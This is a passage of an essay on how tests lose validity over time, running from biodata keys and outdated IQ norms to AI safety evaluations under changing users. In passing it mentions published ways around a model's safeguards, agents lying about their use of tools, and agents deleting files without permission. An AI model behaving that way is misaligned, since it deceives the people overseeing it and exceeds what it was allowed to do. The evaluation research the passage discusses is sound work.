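3. They repeated the process with four more groups of organizations and kept only the questions that worked in all five groups. By then they had data on more than 10,000 supervisors in 39 organizations, and 41 questions were left.
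4. They froze the key and tried it on about 11,000 other supervisors in 79 organizations.

The average validity was .36 after corrections, with a standard deviation of .08 across organizations, so nine in ten organizations should expect at least .26. These figures are for ratings of supervisors' abilities. Validity was slightly lower and more variable for ratings of their job duties. It changed little with the supervisors' age, sex, race, education or experience.

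The data span 1974 to 1985, so some of the successful tests took place 11 years after the work began. Rothstein and colleagues call the validities "stable across time" in their abstract, but they acknowledge in the discussion that they didn't examine stability over time directly. They never compared earlier years with later ones. They also date the final key to 1980, so the latest test came only about five years after they had finished choosing the questions.

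### Does breadth make a test last?

Rothstein and colleagues suggest that the methods that make a scoring key work across organizations may also keep it working over time. More generally, a test should stay valid longer if its designers build it with data from many settings and keep only the items that work in all of them for reasons they can explain.

Trying test questions at a second company could plausibly help a test stay valid over time, because two companies today differ in some of the ways that one company will change over ten years, such as who applies, who manages them and what the company rewards. A question that depends on a quirk of the first company will probably fail at the second, so the test's designers can remove it before the first company changes.

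But Rothstein and colleagues combined many organizations, a very large sample and a requirement to explain each item, so their results can't show which of these mattered. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Generalizable Biographical Data Validity Can Be Achieved Without Multi-Organizational Development and Keying* (Carlson, Scullen and colleagues, 1999), suggests that the number of organizations may have mattered least. It examined a questionnaire for managers with a scoring key that came entirely from Standard Oil of New Jersey, where the original research had covered just 443 managers.

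In a later sample of 1,745 managers at Standard Oil, scores correlated .52 with measures of career success. Among 7,334 managers in 24 other organizations, the average correlation with how far they had been promoted, allowing for their years of experience, was .48. After corrections it was .53 and varied very little between organizations. The correlation was lower for women (.35) than for men (.53), perhaps because few women had yet risen far enough for their careers to differ much.

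Carlson and colleagues also tested whether the key's validity declined over time. Their data covered ten years and extended to 11 years after the key's construction. The correlation between a study's date and its validity was slightly positive, at .14, whereas a decline would have made it negative. With only 24 organizations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.28 to .51. The study rules out a collapse like the one from .74 to .07, but not a slow decline.

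They list four things that seem to help a key generalize: a good reason to expect that it will, a sound measure of success, separate evidence for each item, and an adequate sample. They suggest that the key's other strengths may have made up for the relatively small Standard Oil sample. They doubt that developing the key in more companies would have helped, since it is hard to see why managing well should differ so much between companies.

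The breadth hypothesis needs some revision, because a test can apparently be broad in what its questions cover even if all its data come from one place. The Standard Oil questions concerned management in general, and the managers came from several departments and levels. For both successful questionnaires, someone had to justify every item, which is a more likely explanation for their success than the number of organizations involved. The evidence is still thin, since both studies concern supervisors or managers, and Frank Erwin, who worked on both, was employed by the firm whose technical reports describe the questionnaires.

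Insisting on reasons may also make a test less predictive. Van Rijn cites research in which scoring keys based purely on data predicted better than keys based on judgement, even after cross-validation. An employer that hires once and doesn't need a durable test might sensibly prefer a key based on data. Discarding questions can have little effect on validity, though. In another study that van Rijn describes, federal researchers removed 20 of 64 biodata questions to reduce differences between ethnic groups and between men and women, and validity fell only from .33 to .32.

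Testing in many settings is unlikely to help against a change that affects all of them at once. Comparing 39 companies in the 1970s could show which questions depended on a particular company, but not which depended on conditions in that decade. This limit may be more serious for AI, because companies that build their chatbots on the same model can all be affected on the same day if someone publishes a way around its safeguards.

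### An experiment for AI evaluations

Researchers could test the hypothesis with conversations from 20 chatbot deployments over at least a year. They would also need 30 chatbot systems that stay unchanged throughout, including their prompts and safeguards.

At the start, the researchers use ten of the deployments to build tests of equal size. Ten narrow tests each take their cases from one deployment, and a set of broad tests takes cases from all ten. Each test has two versions: one includes any case that separates well-behaved systems from badly behaved ones, and the other also requires a written reason why the case should matter elsewhere. To avoid repeating the mistake with the 38 salespeople, the researchers choose these cases using systems other than the 30 they will study.

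They then run every test once on the 30 systems and save the scores. Every three months, they collect new conversations from the ten deployments they haven't used and replay them to the same 30 systems, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. The grader and the rules stay the same. A test's validity is the correlation between the systems' original scores on it and their failure rates on the new conversations.

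Under the hypothesis, this correlation should fall more slowly for broad tests than for narrow ones, regardless of where each starts. Suppose it falls from .80 to .75 in a year for the broad tests. If it falls from .60 to .55 for the narrow tests, both have lost the same amount, so the broad tests are better but don't stay valid longer. If it falls from .60 to .35 for the narrow tests, the result supports the hypothesis. Comparing the versions with and without written reasons would show whether the reasons have a separate effect, which the biodata studies couldn't do.

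Thirty systems may be too few to detect small differences, because a correlation of .60 among 30 systems could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from .31 to .79. The researchers should also replay new conversations from the original ten deployments, because a company with one product may find that a narrow test keeps working better for that product, regardless of how it performs in other deployments.

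Because the systems, rules and grader stay fixed, any decline would come from changes in what users ask. A year with a sudden change across all the deployments would be especially informative. If the broad tests held up until then but failed afterwards along with the narrow ones, companies would learn that they need new test cases after such a change, even if the original test was broad.

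## When the comparison group grows old

A hiring test can still predict performance well after its scores have become misleading. Suppose an insurer's applicants all improve by the same amount on a reasoning test over 20 years. The test still ranks them correctly, but a score that was once exceptional is now ordinary. This doesn't affect an employer that hires the highest scorers, but one that hires anybody in the "top 10%", according to a table in the old test manual, will find that far more than 10% of its applicants qualify.

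### How a raw score gets its meaning

A raw score, such as 34 correct answers, depends on how many questions the test has, how hard they are and how much time people get. *The Dutch review process for evaluating the quality of psychological tests* (Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues, 2010) describes three ways to interpret such a score, only the first of which uses reference norms. A publisher can compare it with the scores of a reference group. Experts can decide what score shows mastery of a subject. Or researchers can find the score above which people tend to succeed at something else, such as a job.

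IQ tests use the first method. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and sets their average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 70 therefore means a score two standard deviations below the average of that sample, in the year the publisher tested it.

Over the twentieth century, scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries. James Flynn documented the rise systematically in the 1980s, and psychologists call it the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites two large meta-analyses that put the gain at about three IQ points a decade.

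When scores are rising, old norms are flattering, because they compare today's test-takers with a weaker group. At 0.3 points a year, the average person tested on 20-year-old norms scores

100 + 20 × 0.3 = 106

A score of 70 is then 36 points below average instead of 30, or 2.4 standard deviations instead of 2. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of children would score below 70 on fresh norms but only 0.8% on the old ones, with no change in anyone's ability. The share above 130, a common threshold for gifted programmes, rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. Six points make little difference to a typical pupil, but many school decisions concern pupils with very low or very high scores.

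The rate varies between countries. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives three points a decade for the United States but seven or eight for some other countries. The Danish study cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and a broader synthesis that found declines in 13 countries. Where scores are falling, old norms give people lower scores than current norms would.

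Parts of one test can also age at different speeds. *To g or Not to g?* studied 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found that gains differed substantially between subtests. In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, a study of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, scores rose on all 12 subtests between 1992 and 2007. By 2016 researchers had data on only three of them, and scores on one, verbal analogies, had fallen by 0.3 points a year since 1992. The sample was only about 200 people, all from selected occupations, so we can infer little about Austria as a whole. But the results show that a single correction for a whole test can be wrong for some of its parts.

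### What new norms did to diagnoses

American schools must give children an IQ test when assessing them for special education, and must reassess those they accept at least once every three years. A diagnosis of intellectual disability usually requires a score of about 70 or below, along with difficulties in everyday life. In 1991, the publisher of the WISC, a widely used children's IQ test, replaced its 1974 version. Some children therefore took their first test on the old norms and their second on the new ones, while others took both on the old norms.

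Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci compared these groups in 2003. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* (Kanaya and Ceci, 2018) reports that low-scoring children in that study lost about five points when they moved to the new norms. This is almost exactly the loss predicted by the American rate of gain, which is 0.31 points a year, or 5.3 points over 17 years. Many of these children had first scored between 70 and 75, so the drop was often enough to change their diagnosis, and diagnoses of intellectual disability rose significantly. Children who took the old version twice gained less than a point, and their diagnoses did not rise significantly.

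This second group rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the children were falling behind as they got older. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* describes the resulting national pattern, in which placements for intellectual disability reached their lowest point near the end of a test's use, then rose sharply when a harder version arrived. An official who saw only the yearly totals might have thought that schools had improved and then got worse.

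Outdated norms affect a decision only as much as the decision depends on the score. Kanaya and Ceci's 2018 study followed 109 children with a diagnosis of emotional disturbance. The 25 who moved from the 1974 norms to the 1991 norms lost 7.6 points on average, yet children who changed norms were not significantly more likely to change diagnosis than those who didn't. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect, as Kanaya and Ceci acknowledge, but the contrast with intellectual disability makes sense because schools don't diagnose emotional disturbance from an IQ cut-off.

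### Correcting old scores in death-penalty cases

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, so a few IQ points can help decide whether a prisoner lives. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary of the Cornell research, the year of the test can change the outcome. Retesting the prisoner doesn't fully solve the problem, because the diagnosis requires that the disability began in childhood, so old school records are important evidence.

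American courts have disagreed about whether to correct such scores. Flynn argued that they should, because an IQ is only meaningful as a comparison with people of the same age at the same time. Opponents reply that psychologists don't normally adjust scores this way, and that an average gain across a population may not apply to one defendant.

Their second objection is mistaken about what the correction assumes. Suppose a boy scored 74 on norms that were then 20 years old. Correcting his score assumes that other children had improved, not that he had. If the true average for his age had risen from 100 to 106 on the old scale, he was 32 points below average rather than 26, so his corrected score is 68.

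A better objection is that nobody knows the exact rate for his age group, his score level and those particular years. If the gains had stopped halfway through the 20 years, the right figure would be 71, which is above 70. Random measurement error is also typically four or five points, so neither 68 nor 71 is precise enough to decide the case alone. Still, the uncorrected 74 is the least defensible of the three, unless there is evidence that the population had made no gains.

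### How old may norms be?

Organizations that review psychological tests have tried to set limits on the age of norms. EFPA's *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), from the European federation of psychologists' associations, compares several national systems with its own:

| Review system | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| German | 8 years without evidence that the norms still suit their use | May lower the rating |
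| Dutch | 15 years | Warning that the norms are out of date |
| Dutch | 20 years | Norms no longer usable |
| Spanish | 20 years | Adequate, with shortcomings |
| Spanish | 25 years | Unacceptable |
| European | 10 years | No longer "excellent" |
| European | 20 years | Inadequate |

EFPA admits that there is no consensus on how long norms remain valid, and allows reviewers to adjust its limits to the circumstances. The AERA standards set no deadline and require only that publishers renew norms often enough to keep interpretations accurate.

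The Dutch committee on testing, COTAN, explains where its numbers came from. In its rating manual, COTAN (2010) starts with the Flynn effect. Three points a decade makes 4.5 points in 15 years, which is about one standard error of measurement, the typical random error in a score. For a test with a reliability of .91, that error is

15 × √(1 − .91) = 4.5

So after 15 years, the error from old norms is as large as the typical random error. This is a reasonable way to choose a limit, but it is rather lenient, because old norms shift everyone's score in the same direction, while random errors raise some scores and lower others.

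There is much less evidence for other kinds of test. COTAN knew of no general trend for personality questionnaires, so it compared a few old and new Dutch manuals. On an occupational interests questionnaire, the averages for some scales had moved by up to two standard deviations in 16 years. American research found that anxiety scores had risen by about one standard deviation in 40 years. COTAN then weighed what was desirable against what was practical, and applied the same 15- and 20-year limits to every test.

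Its own figures imply very different time limits. The 4.5-point shift it allows for IQ is 0.3 standard deviations. At a steady pace, anxiety scores would shift that far in 12 years, but scores on the fastest-changing interest scales would take only about two and a half. Even an IQ test would reach the limit in about six years in a country that gains seven points a decade. The interest scales may exaggerate the problem, because the publisher had also changed some of the questions. Still, 15 years is a compromise based largely on IQ tests, and a poor guide to how long norms last in general.

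Evers and colleagues explain that COTAN's rule lets a test's authors keep old norms if they provide data showing that the norms still hold, for example that the average score of a particular subgroup hasn't changed. This costs much less than testing a whole new sample. Without an incentive like this, publishers may neither check their old norms nor collect new ones. In 2009, COTAN rated the norms of most Dutch tests insufficient, though age was only one of the possible reasons.

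### What renorming costs

Renewing the norms fixes comparisons with people today but disrupts comparisons with the past. For example, the scale of the SAT, the American college admission test, dated from 1941, when the average verbal score was set at 500 for the roughly 10,000 students who took the test that spring. By the early 1990s, a far larger and more varied group was taking it, and the averages had fallen to about 425 for verbal and 480 for mathematics. A student who scored 450 on both might have thought they were equally good at the two subjects, but they were above average in verbal and below average in mathematics.

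In 1995, the College Board, which owns the SAT, recentered the scale on students who had graduated in 1990, so that both averages were again close to 500. The average verbal score rose by about 75 points and the average mathematics score by about 25, though students had not improved at either. Critics accused the College Board of hiding a decline in standards. Anyone could still track the decline, but only by using the tables the College Board had published for converting old scores into new ones.

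The right scale depended on the purpose. A college choosing among that year's applicants could use either, a student comparing themselves with others needed the new one, and a historian of American education needed the same scale for every year. For AI evaluations, this is a reason to keep the original scores and test cases when replacing a comparison group, and to run at least some systems against both the old group and the new one.

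### "Below expert level"

Many claims about AI systems depend on reference norms, even without a norm table. Common examples are that a model performs "below expert level", offers "no more help than a web search" or is "safer than the previous model". Each claim depends on a comparison group that can change.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of professional human forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead per question:

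| Season | Professionals' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

In about a year, the professionals' lead fell from 20 points to 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anyone extrapolating the trend from the first four seasons would have predicted that the lead would keep growing.

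Most of this change probably came from the bots rather than the people. It overturns present-tense claims such as "AI forecasters are far behind professionals", but doesn't affect dated results for particular bots. The forecasting writer Robert de Neufville made such a claim in 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that it had probably been true at the time but that the bots were now close to human performance.

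The answer also depends on who is in each group. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, and that four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. But de Neufville's leaderboard for 20 August 2026 had a bot in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which had a different field of human competitors. A claim that AI has or hasn't reached "expert level" therefore needs to specify the experts, the systems and the date.

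An employer's standard can contain the same kind of hidden comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models did the research group Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it expects of its employees. If those employees produce better work with AI's help, Epoch may expect more of them, and a model with unchanged abilities would then fall further short.

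### When the control group won't work without AI

A human comparison group can also become impossible to recruit. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it measured whether AI helps experienced programmers. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%).

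METR began a second trial that August, covering more than 800 tasks, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that these figures were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20.

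Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 18 hours each and the other two take two hours each, so AI cuts the total from 200 hours to 148, or by 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining eight take 160 hours by hand and 144 with AI, and the measured saving is 10%.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI for this reason. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made some developers less willing to work without AI, so the change in attitudes was probably not the only cause. But the first trial's 19% slowdown is clearly a poor guide to AI's effect on programmers in 2026, and METR could no longer update it by repeating the same experiment.

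It considered several new designs. Higher pay and shorter sessions might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but might deter even more of the keenest AI users. Giving everyone the same task would remove their choice of tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this last design, with the further change that everyone used AI. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of model-training software run faster, some with Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids asking anyone to work without AI, but it measures only how much more Fable 5 helps than Opus 4.6. To work out how much Fable 5 helps compared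 with no AI, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 does, which has become hard to measure.

### "No more help than a web search"

The same difficulty affects uplift studies whose control group uses a search engine, because search engines now show AI-written answers too. In an invented example, a company tests whether its chatbot helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task. The success rate is 10% with a search engine and 12% with the chatbot. The company accepts any increase under five percentage points, so the chatbot passes. Two years later, search engines have improved, and the success rate is 20% with search alone and 23% with the company's new chatbot. The new chatbot also passes, even though its users succeed nearly twice as often as the first chatbot's users did.

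The three-point difference measures how much this chatbot adds to what people can already do, but a government deciding how well to prepare for an attack needs the 23%. A report that gives only the difference will lose most of its value when search engines change. If it gives both success rates and describes the search tools, later readers can see what happened. Researchers could keep the old comparison by forbidding the control group to use AI, but the result would describe a kind of web search that fewer and fewer people do.

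### "Safer than the previous model"

Evaluators often compare a system with its predecessor, which avoids these problems with human control groups. In November, for example, METR (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Companies can make claims about safety in the same form as this claim about ability.

The danger is that small changes accumulate. Suppose the chatbot with the 1.25% failure rate has five successors, and the company releases each one if it is no more than a tenth worse than the model before. In the worst case, the fifth successor fails at a rate of

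1.25% × 1.1⁵ = 2.01%

This is over the company's original limit of 2%, even though every release met the rule. The company would also struggle to notice the individual steps. In a test of 2,000 conversations, the first step would raise the expected number of failures from 25 to 27 or 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Comparing every new model with the original as well as the previous one would show the trend. This is easier with software than with people, because the children of 1974 can't take a new test as children, but a company that has kept an old model and its surrounding software can run it on this year's conversations. The old and new models are then tested on the same cases on the same day, so there are no old norms to correct. Companies that rely on another firm's model can do this only while that firm keeps it available.

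### Results that need no comparison group

Results judged against written rules, like the chatbot's 1.25%, don't depend on reference norms. Neither do findings about whether an agent can break into a specified server or how often it deletes files without permission. These results would mean the same thing if every rival improved tomorrow, though they could still become outdated for other reasons.

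Two kinds of comparison are also unaffected when norms age. EFPA doesn't require norms for a test used only to rank a group of applicants and choose the best, because the applicants are compared only with one another. A hospital doesn't need norms either if it tries three chatbots on the same conversations and buys the best, as long as it doesn't later cite the result as evidence that its chatbot is one of the best on the market. Evers and colleagues also exempt tests that compare a person with themselves over time. The equivalent for AI is tracking one system's failure rate from month to month.

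Even a result judged against written rules can become outdated if its cut-off came from a comparison. Suppose the company set its 2% limit to match the failure rate of trained helpline staff. If better training lowers their rate to 1%, the chatbot's 1.25% rate, which used to be better than theirs, will be worse. COTAN applies its age limits to cut-offs as well as to norm tables, and a company could do the same by recording where each limit came from and when someone last checked it.

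## When the users or their requests change

Suppose the company with the 1.25% failure rate leaves its chatbot, its rules and its grader exactly as they were at launch. Over the next year the product catches on with teenagers, whose share of sensitive conversations rises from 5% to 30%. If the chatbot still mishandles 1% of adults' conversations and 6% of teenagers', the overall failure rate is now

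0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%

The chatbot is as safe for adults and for teenagers as it was at launch, but the product is over its 2% limit. It reached the limit when teenagers accounted for 20% of conversations, since 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2%.

### Two kinds of change

In this example, only the proportions of the user groups have changed. The members of a group can also start asking for different things or asking in a different way. *The AI Evaluability Gap* mentions customers who learn to game a chatbot. Similarly, teenagers who used to ask about exam stress may start asking about extreme diets, and the failure rate on their requests may rise from 6% to 9%.

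If both changes happen together, the overall rate becomes

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 9% = 3.4%

The new mix of users accounts for 1.25 points of the 2.15-point rise, and the teenagers' new requests account for the other 0.9. At launch, when teenagers were only 5% of users, the same requests would have added just 0.15 points, so the problem would have been easy to overlook.

A change in the mix of users can also hide an improvement. Suppose the company releases a better version, which fails in 0.8% of adults' conversations and 5% of teenagers'. If teenagers account for 30% of conversations, the overall failure rate is 2.06%, up from 1.25%. The new version does better than the old one with both groups, but a manager who sees only the totals will think the chatbot has got worse. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

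What counts as a change of mix depends on how finely the company divides its users. If it sorts teenagers' conversations by topic, a move from exams to diets becomes a change of mix, and the old results may be enough to deal with it. But sorting more finely leaves fewer test conversations in each group.

Even when requests are divided into narrowly defined tasks, two groups of users can bring the same task to the same model and get different results. In its March report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude graded the conversations and judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about five percentage points more often. The gap was about three points between users with the same narrowly defined task, and about four after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of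 use and the country. Anthropic measured success rather than safety, and early adopters may simply be different kinds of people from later users.

### Reweighting an old result

When only the mix has changed, the company can update its result without running a new test. It multiplies each group's measured failure rate by the group's new share, then adds up the results:

new overall rate = Σ (new share of group × measured failure rate of group)

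This amounts to giving every conversation in the old test a weight, equal to its group's new share divided by its old share. Each adult conversation gets a weight of 0.70/0.95 = 0.74, and each teenage one a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6. The estimate now leans heavily on 100 conversations, which makes it less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 2,000² / (1,900 × 0.74² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 860

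By this measure, the reweighted test of 2,000 conversations gives about as much information as 860 conversations drawn from the new mix. Even this figure is too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in every group. They vary more among teenagers because failures are more common there, and allowing for this lowers the figure to about 460.

The teenage failure rate is the weak point, because six failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%, or from 2% to 13% by a more cautious method. With teenagers at 30% of users, that uncertainty alone puts the overall rate between 1.6% and 4.3%, so the company can't be sure whether it is over the limit. The 20% crossing point is just as uncertain, since the product would reach the limit with teenagers at 9% of users if their true failure rate is 12%, but not until 50% if it is 3%.

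The best remedy is to grade more teenage conversations. Another 400 with the same failure rate would narrow the range for teenagers to about 4% to 8%, whereas 400 more adult conversations would barely help. The company could also have prepared by splitting its original 2,000 conversations evenly between adults and teenagers. Its launch estimate would have been slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points instead of 0.25, but the standard error for the 30% mix would have been 0.32 instead of 0.73. A company that expects its users to change should give small groups a larger share of the test conversations than their current share of users.

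### When reweighting is enough

Reweighting can replace a new test if the company knows each group's new share, the old test included enough cases from every group in the new mix, and each group still makes the kind of requests the company tested. The system, the rules and the grader must also be unchanged.

The shares are hard to measure because many chatbots learn a user's age only from what the user declares, and some teenagers will claim to be adults. The company then counts their conversations as adult ones, which makes the adult failure rate look worse, and it can't tell that teenagers are the cause.

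A group that was missing from the test is a bigger problem, because there is no measured failure rate to multiply by its share. Suppose the company launches in Spain while the teenage share is still 5%, and Spanish speakers soon account for 10% of conversations. The company can only calculate how high the failure rate in Spanish conversations would have to be to push the overall rate to 2%. The other 90% of conversations contribute 0.9 × 1.25% = 1.125 percentage points, so the overall rate stays under 2% as long as the product fails in fewer than 8.75% of the Spanish ones. That threshold helps the company decide how urgently to test in Spanish, but it still needs the test to find the actual rate.

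AI systems often gain users who write in new languages. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest since July 2023. A developer that tested only in English can't get a failure rate for Burmese by reweighting its English results.

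A new use causes the same difficulty, even if the users are familiar. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. They had each of five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then used the failure rates to predict those in real use two to three years later. For three of the models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five, 95% were within a factor of 11. This is respectable for such old conversations, given that the failure rates ranged over four orders of magnitude.

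The old conversations were much less useful for six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model works as an agent, such as lying about its use of tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for a set of eight categories that includes all six, so a few extreme cases may have inflated it. A second measure, which allows for chance in counting rare events, also showed significantly larger errors for the six. People rarely used ChatGPT as an agent in 2023, so the conversations from that year contained hardly any agent tasks, and reweighting them could not have fixed this.

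Changes within a group are the hardest to notice because the old data don't show them. When the teenagers move on to extreme diets, reweighting still gives 2.5%, while the true rate is 3.4%. The company can discover this only by grading some new conversations from each group. It may never prove that the teenage rate has risen, because the original 6% was so uncertain that even a perfectly measured 9% would be consistent with no change. But the decision depends on the current rate, which the new sample provides.

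### How fast real users have changed

OpenAI publishes statistics on consumer use of ChatGPT, based on a language model's classification of a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all the files and found large changes in just over two years:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
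| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Some of these changes were gradual enough to anticipate. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady fall in work messages up to December 2025. Other changes can follow a new feature. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests reached 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image tool in April, although they had been growing since the start of the year. Local changes can also be faster than global figures show. In France and Czechia, people aged 35 and over increased their share of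 messages by more than ten percentage points in a year.

Claude's users changed faster still. Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on its consumer product between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It attributes the change partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx of more casual users. The casual users may remain after term starts and the holiday effect ends.

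Use also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more about medical and emotional problems. Just before the American tax deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test built from one weekday's conversations would therefore underrepresent the subjects people raise more often at weekends. A company that compares February with November may also mistake the effect of a school holiday for a lasting change in its users.

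Independent researchers can't see this traffic, so they ask people to donate their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) covers 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Over time, its participants raised a wider range of topics, including more about physical and mental health, and more of them treated ChatGPT as a companion. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people added something personal to a practical request grew to at least a fifth. These conversations were less often in the country's dominant language, so a test in that language alone would miss many of them. People who donate their chats may not be typical, but both studies found, as OpenAI did, that personal conversations had become more common.

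Individual users also change their habits. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a running total, which can't go down.

All these figures depend on what the researchers counted. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), Rijo points out that OpenAI has revised its earlier statistics. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and academic economists put non-work use above 70% by June 2025, but the revised series puts it at only 67.8% for September 2026. Comparing the old paper with the new data would suggest that work's share of ChatGPT use had risen, when the revised series shows that it fell.

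OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so some of the apparent decline in programming may come from programmers who switched products. Anthropic saw a similar shift in coding from its chat product to its developer interface. The OpenAI data also exclude anyone who declared an age under 18, so the chatbot company couldn't use them to estimate how many teenagers to expect.

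None of these studies reports how often the model failed with each group, and without those failure rates nobody can tell whether a change in users made a product less safe. With two groups, the overall failure rate changes by the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' failure rates. On ChatGPT, the share of requests that were for work fell by 19.4 percentage points. That shift would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.1 points if other requests fail half a point more often than work requests, and by almost a full point if they fail five points more often.

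Teenagers' share of the invented company's users rose 25 percentage points in one year, more than any group's share in the table rose in two. But ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so it takes a great many new users to change the mix. A small product's mix could change by 25 points if it signed a contract with a few schools.

### Building tests from recent conversations

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by testing each new model on recent conversations with its users. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared this method with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The method correctly predicted whether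 the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the standard test did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard test in 16.

Part of the error in the simulation's predicted rates came from using old conversations. To find out how much, Williams and colleagues replayed two sets of conversations to GPT-5.4, one from when its predecessor was in service and one from when GPT-5.4 itself was. The largest errors came mainly from the software differences described earlier, but a 2.5-fold error would remain without them. An error of that size on a predicted rate of 1.25% would mean a true rate of 3.1%, well over the chatbot company's limit.

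Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates changed while a single model was in service. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during this time, so changes in users can't explain all the variation. Even so, a rate measured in a model's first week may be a poor guide to the rate in its tenth. The researchers had drawn their conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent ones might have been better.

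This method raises a privacy objection because a company has to keep people's conversations and run them through new systems. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only overall rates. But someone who left the data-sharing setting on may not expect a conversation about an illness to reappear in a test months later, and the details of a story can identify a person even without a name. By mid-2025, most participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* had revealed personal data. The invented company would have even more reason for caution because its test consists of conversations about subjects like self-harm and abuse, some of them with teenagers.

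Protecting privacy also makes the sample less representative. Williams and colleagues excluded people who had opted out, as well as temporary chats, which people may well use for their most sensitive questions. They also excluded business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Reweighting can't make up for these missing conversations, for the same reason it couldn't help with the Spanish speakers.

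Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the results, because only the developer has the recent conversations. WildChat partly solves both problems, since its contributors agreed to publication and anyone can use it. However, its predictions were less accurate in the tests by Williams and colleagues. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations.

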